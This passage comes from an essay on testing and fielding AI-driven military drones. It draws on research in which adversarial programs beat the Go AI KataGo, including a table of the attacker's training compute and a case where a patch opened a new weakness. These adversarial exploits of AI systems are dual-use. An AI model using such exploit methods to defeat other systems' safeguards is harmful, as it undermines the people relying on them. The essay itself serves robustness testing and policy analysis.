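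A weapon's developers would have to give an outside team its old versions as well as the current one. A new adversary loses almost every game against a strong program and learns slowly from its defeats, so Wang and colleagues started training theirs against weak early versions of KataGo, which were public. Even with that access, a failed attack would be weak evidence of safety, as the adversaries that stalled in the nine-round experiment showed.

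The testers should also report how hard they tried. Wang and colleagues give results for their cyclic adversary at several points in its training, against a KataGo that had the passing rule and used 4,096 visits per move:

| Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training compute | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 96% |

The last thousand GPU-days added almost nothing, but a tester who had stopped after the first few hundred might have found no serious weakness. A report is therefore more useful if it gives the attacker's success at each level of computing power, not just the final result. It should also count practice games, because an enemy may have plenty of computing power but few chances to try an attack on the real weapon. A person can copy an exploit somebody else has found without that much computing power or practice,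 as Pelrine did using only the records of the adversary's games.

Every patch needs a new test, because a repair can create a weakness. For example, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early created one. In a Go stand-off called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. Wang and colleagues show a position where the unpatched program passes and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The patched program is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the stand-off and loses by 25.5. One of their adversaries learned to set up such positions repeatedly, and it beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

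The drawback is delay. If 30 graphics processors could share the work evenly, the attack on KataGo's May 2024 network would have taken about ten days to train, and the original cyclic attack about two and a half months. A military could afford more processors, but approval can take longer than the computing. Patt says the Pentagon's process for authorising software can take months or even years, by which time the software may be out of date. As a compromise, the military could run all the old attacks on every patch immediately and keep training new attackers in the background, but commanders would then be using some patches before testing was finished.

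### Limiting the damage in use

An army could divide its fleet between different policies so that one exploit does not defeat every drone. Suppose half of a 100-drone fleet uses one policy and half uses another, and each policy has an independent 5% chance of falling to an exploit. The chance of losing all 100 drones drops from 5% with a single policy to 0.25%. The average loss is still five drones, because there is now a 9.5% chance of losing exactly half the fleet.

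This works only if the policies have different flaws. The low transfer rates between Go programs are encouraging, but people beat all of those programs with the same idea. Successive versions of one network would probably be a poor choice, since the last attacker in the nine-round experiment also beat every earlier victim. Policies that differ in training data and design would be better, though each would need its own tests. An enemy who knows the mixture can also look for a tactic that works reasonably well against all the policies in it.

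Limiting where a weapon operates and what it can attack gives the enemy fewer options and reduces the harm from a mistake. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers should tightly limit the list of targets, so that software trained to find military buses does not also pick out school buses. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to guide drones to the target area before letting them search.

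Restricting a drone to a set area is loosely like playing Go on a small board, where several of the attacks stopped working. But the restriction depends on the drone locating itself correctly, and an enemy may be able to falsify its position. The enemy could also set a trap inside the permitted area.

Human control has a similar gap, because jamming can cut the link to an operator who could otherwise easily see through striped paint. Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy, although a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The operator also can't rely on the weapon to detect when it is failing. KataGo, for example, was wrongly confident in its rings.

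Even without any link to the drones already in the air, commanders can still stop launching more. If each drone normally has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the first three all fail is 1 in 8,000. An army that sends its drones in small groups and stops after three straight failures might lose three to a shared exploit instead of 100. Somebody has to notice the failures quickly for this to work, and it won't help if the enemy saves the exploit for a day when the whole fleet is in the air.

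Tseng and colleagues suggest going further and updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. For a fleet of drones, that would mean retraining on records of failures, which is possible only if the drones can send their data back before they are lost.

### The case for fielding a weapon that is only partly hardened

A weapon that can be beaten is still useful if it does better than the army's alternative for long enough to justify its cost. The Excalibur shell was very effective before Russia adapted, and an army that had waited for a shell nobody could jam would have missed that benefit.

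The Hornet is a stronger example because it costs only about $4,600 according to Vesti.bg, or $6,000 according to RFE/RL. Vesti.bg reports that Ukraine's medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May 2026, and that observers credit them with helping hold back a planned Russian offensive. The Hornet was one of several weapons behind that increase, so its share is unclear. But even if striped paint saved half the trucks, a cheap drone that destroyed the other half would still be worth using. Russia would also have to keep repainting its trucks.

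Patt argues more generally that the ability to adapt decides wars, and that the Pentagon should make it easier to put software into service and change it once it is there. On this view, spending months looking for one more exploit may do more harm than the exploit would. The argument is serious, especially since the Go researchers could never be sure that the next search would find nothing. But each use of a weapon gives the enemy another chance to study it, so an army that expects a short period of surprise may do better to wait until it has enough of the weapons to take advantage of that surprise.

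The argument is most convincing when an exploit makes the weapon miss. Almost all the wartime evidence concerns misses, such as shells that landed in the wrong place and trucks that a classifier might overlook. A missed truck costs a few thousand dollars, and next month's update may fix the problem. But if an exploit leads a drone to attack its own side or a school bus, no update can undo the harm. A quick patch is a reasonable risk for a drone whose operator approves every strike, but a weapon that chooses its own targets should be tested against a new attacker before the patched version flies.
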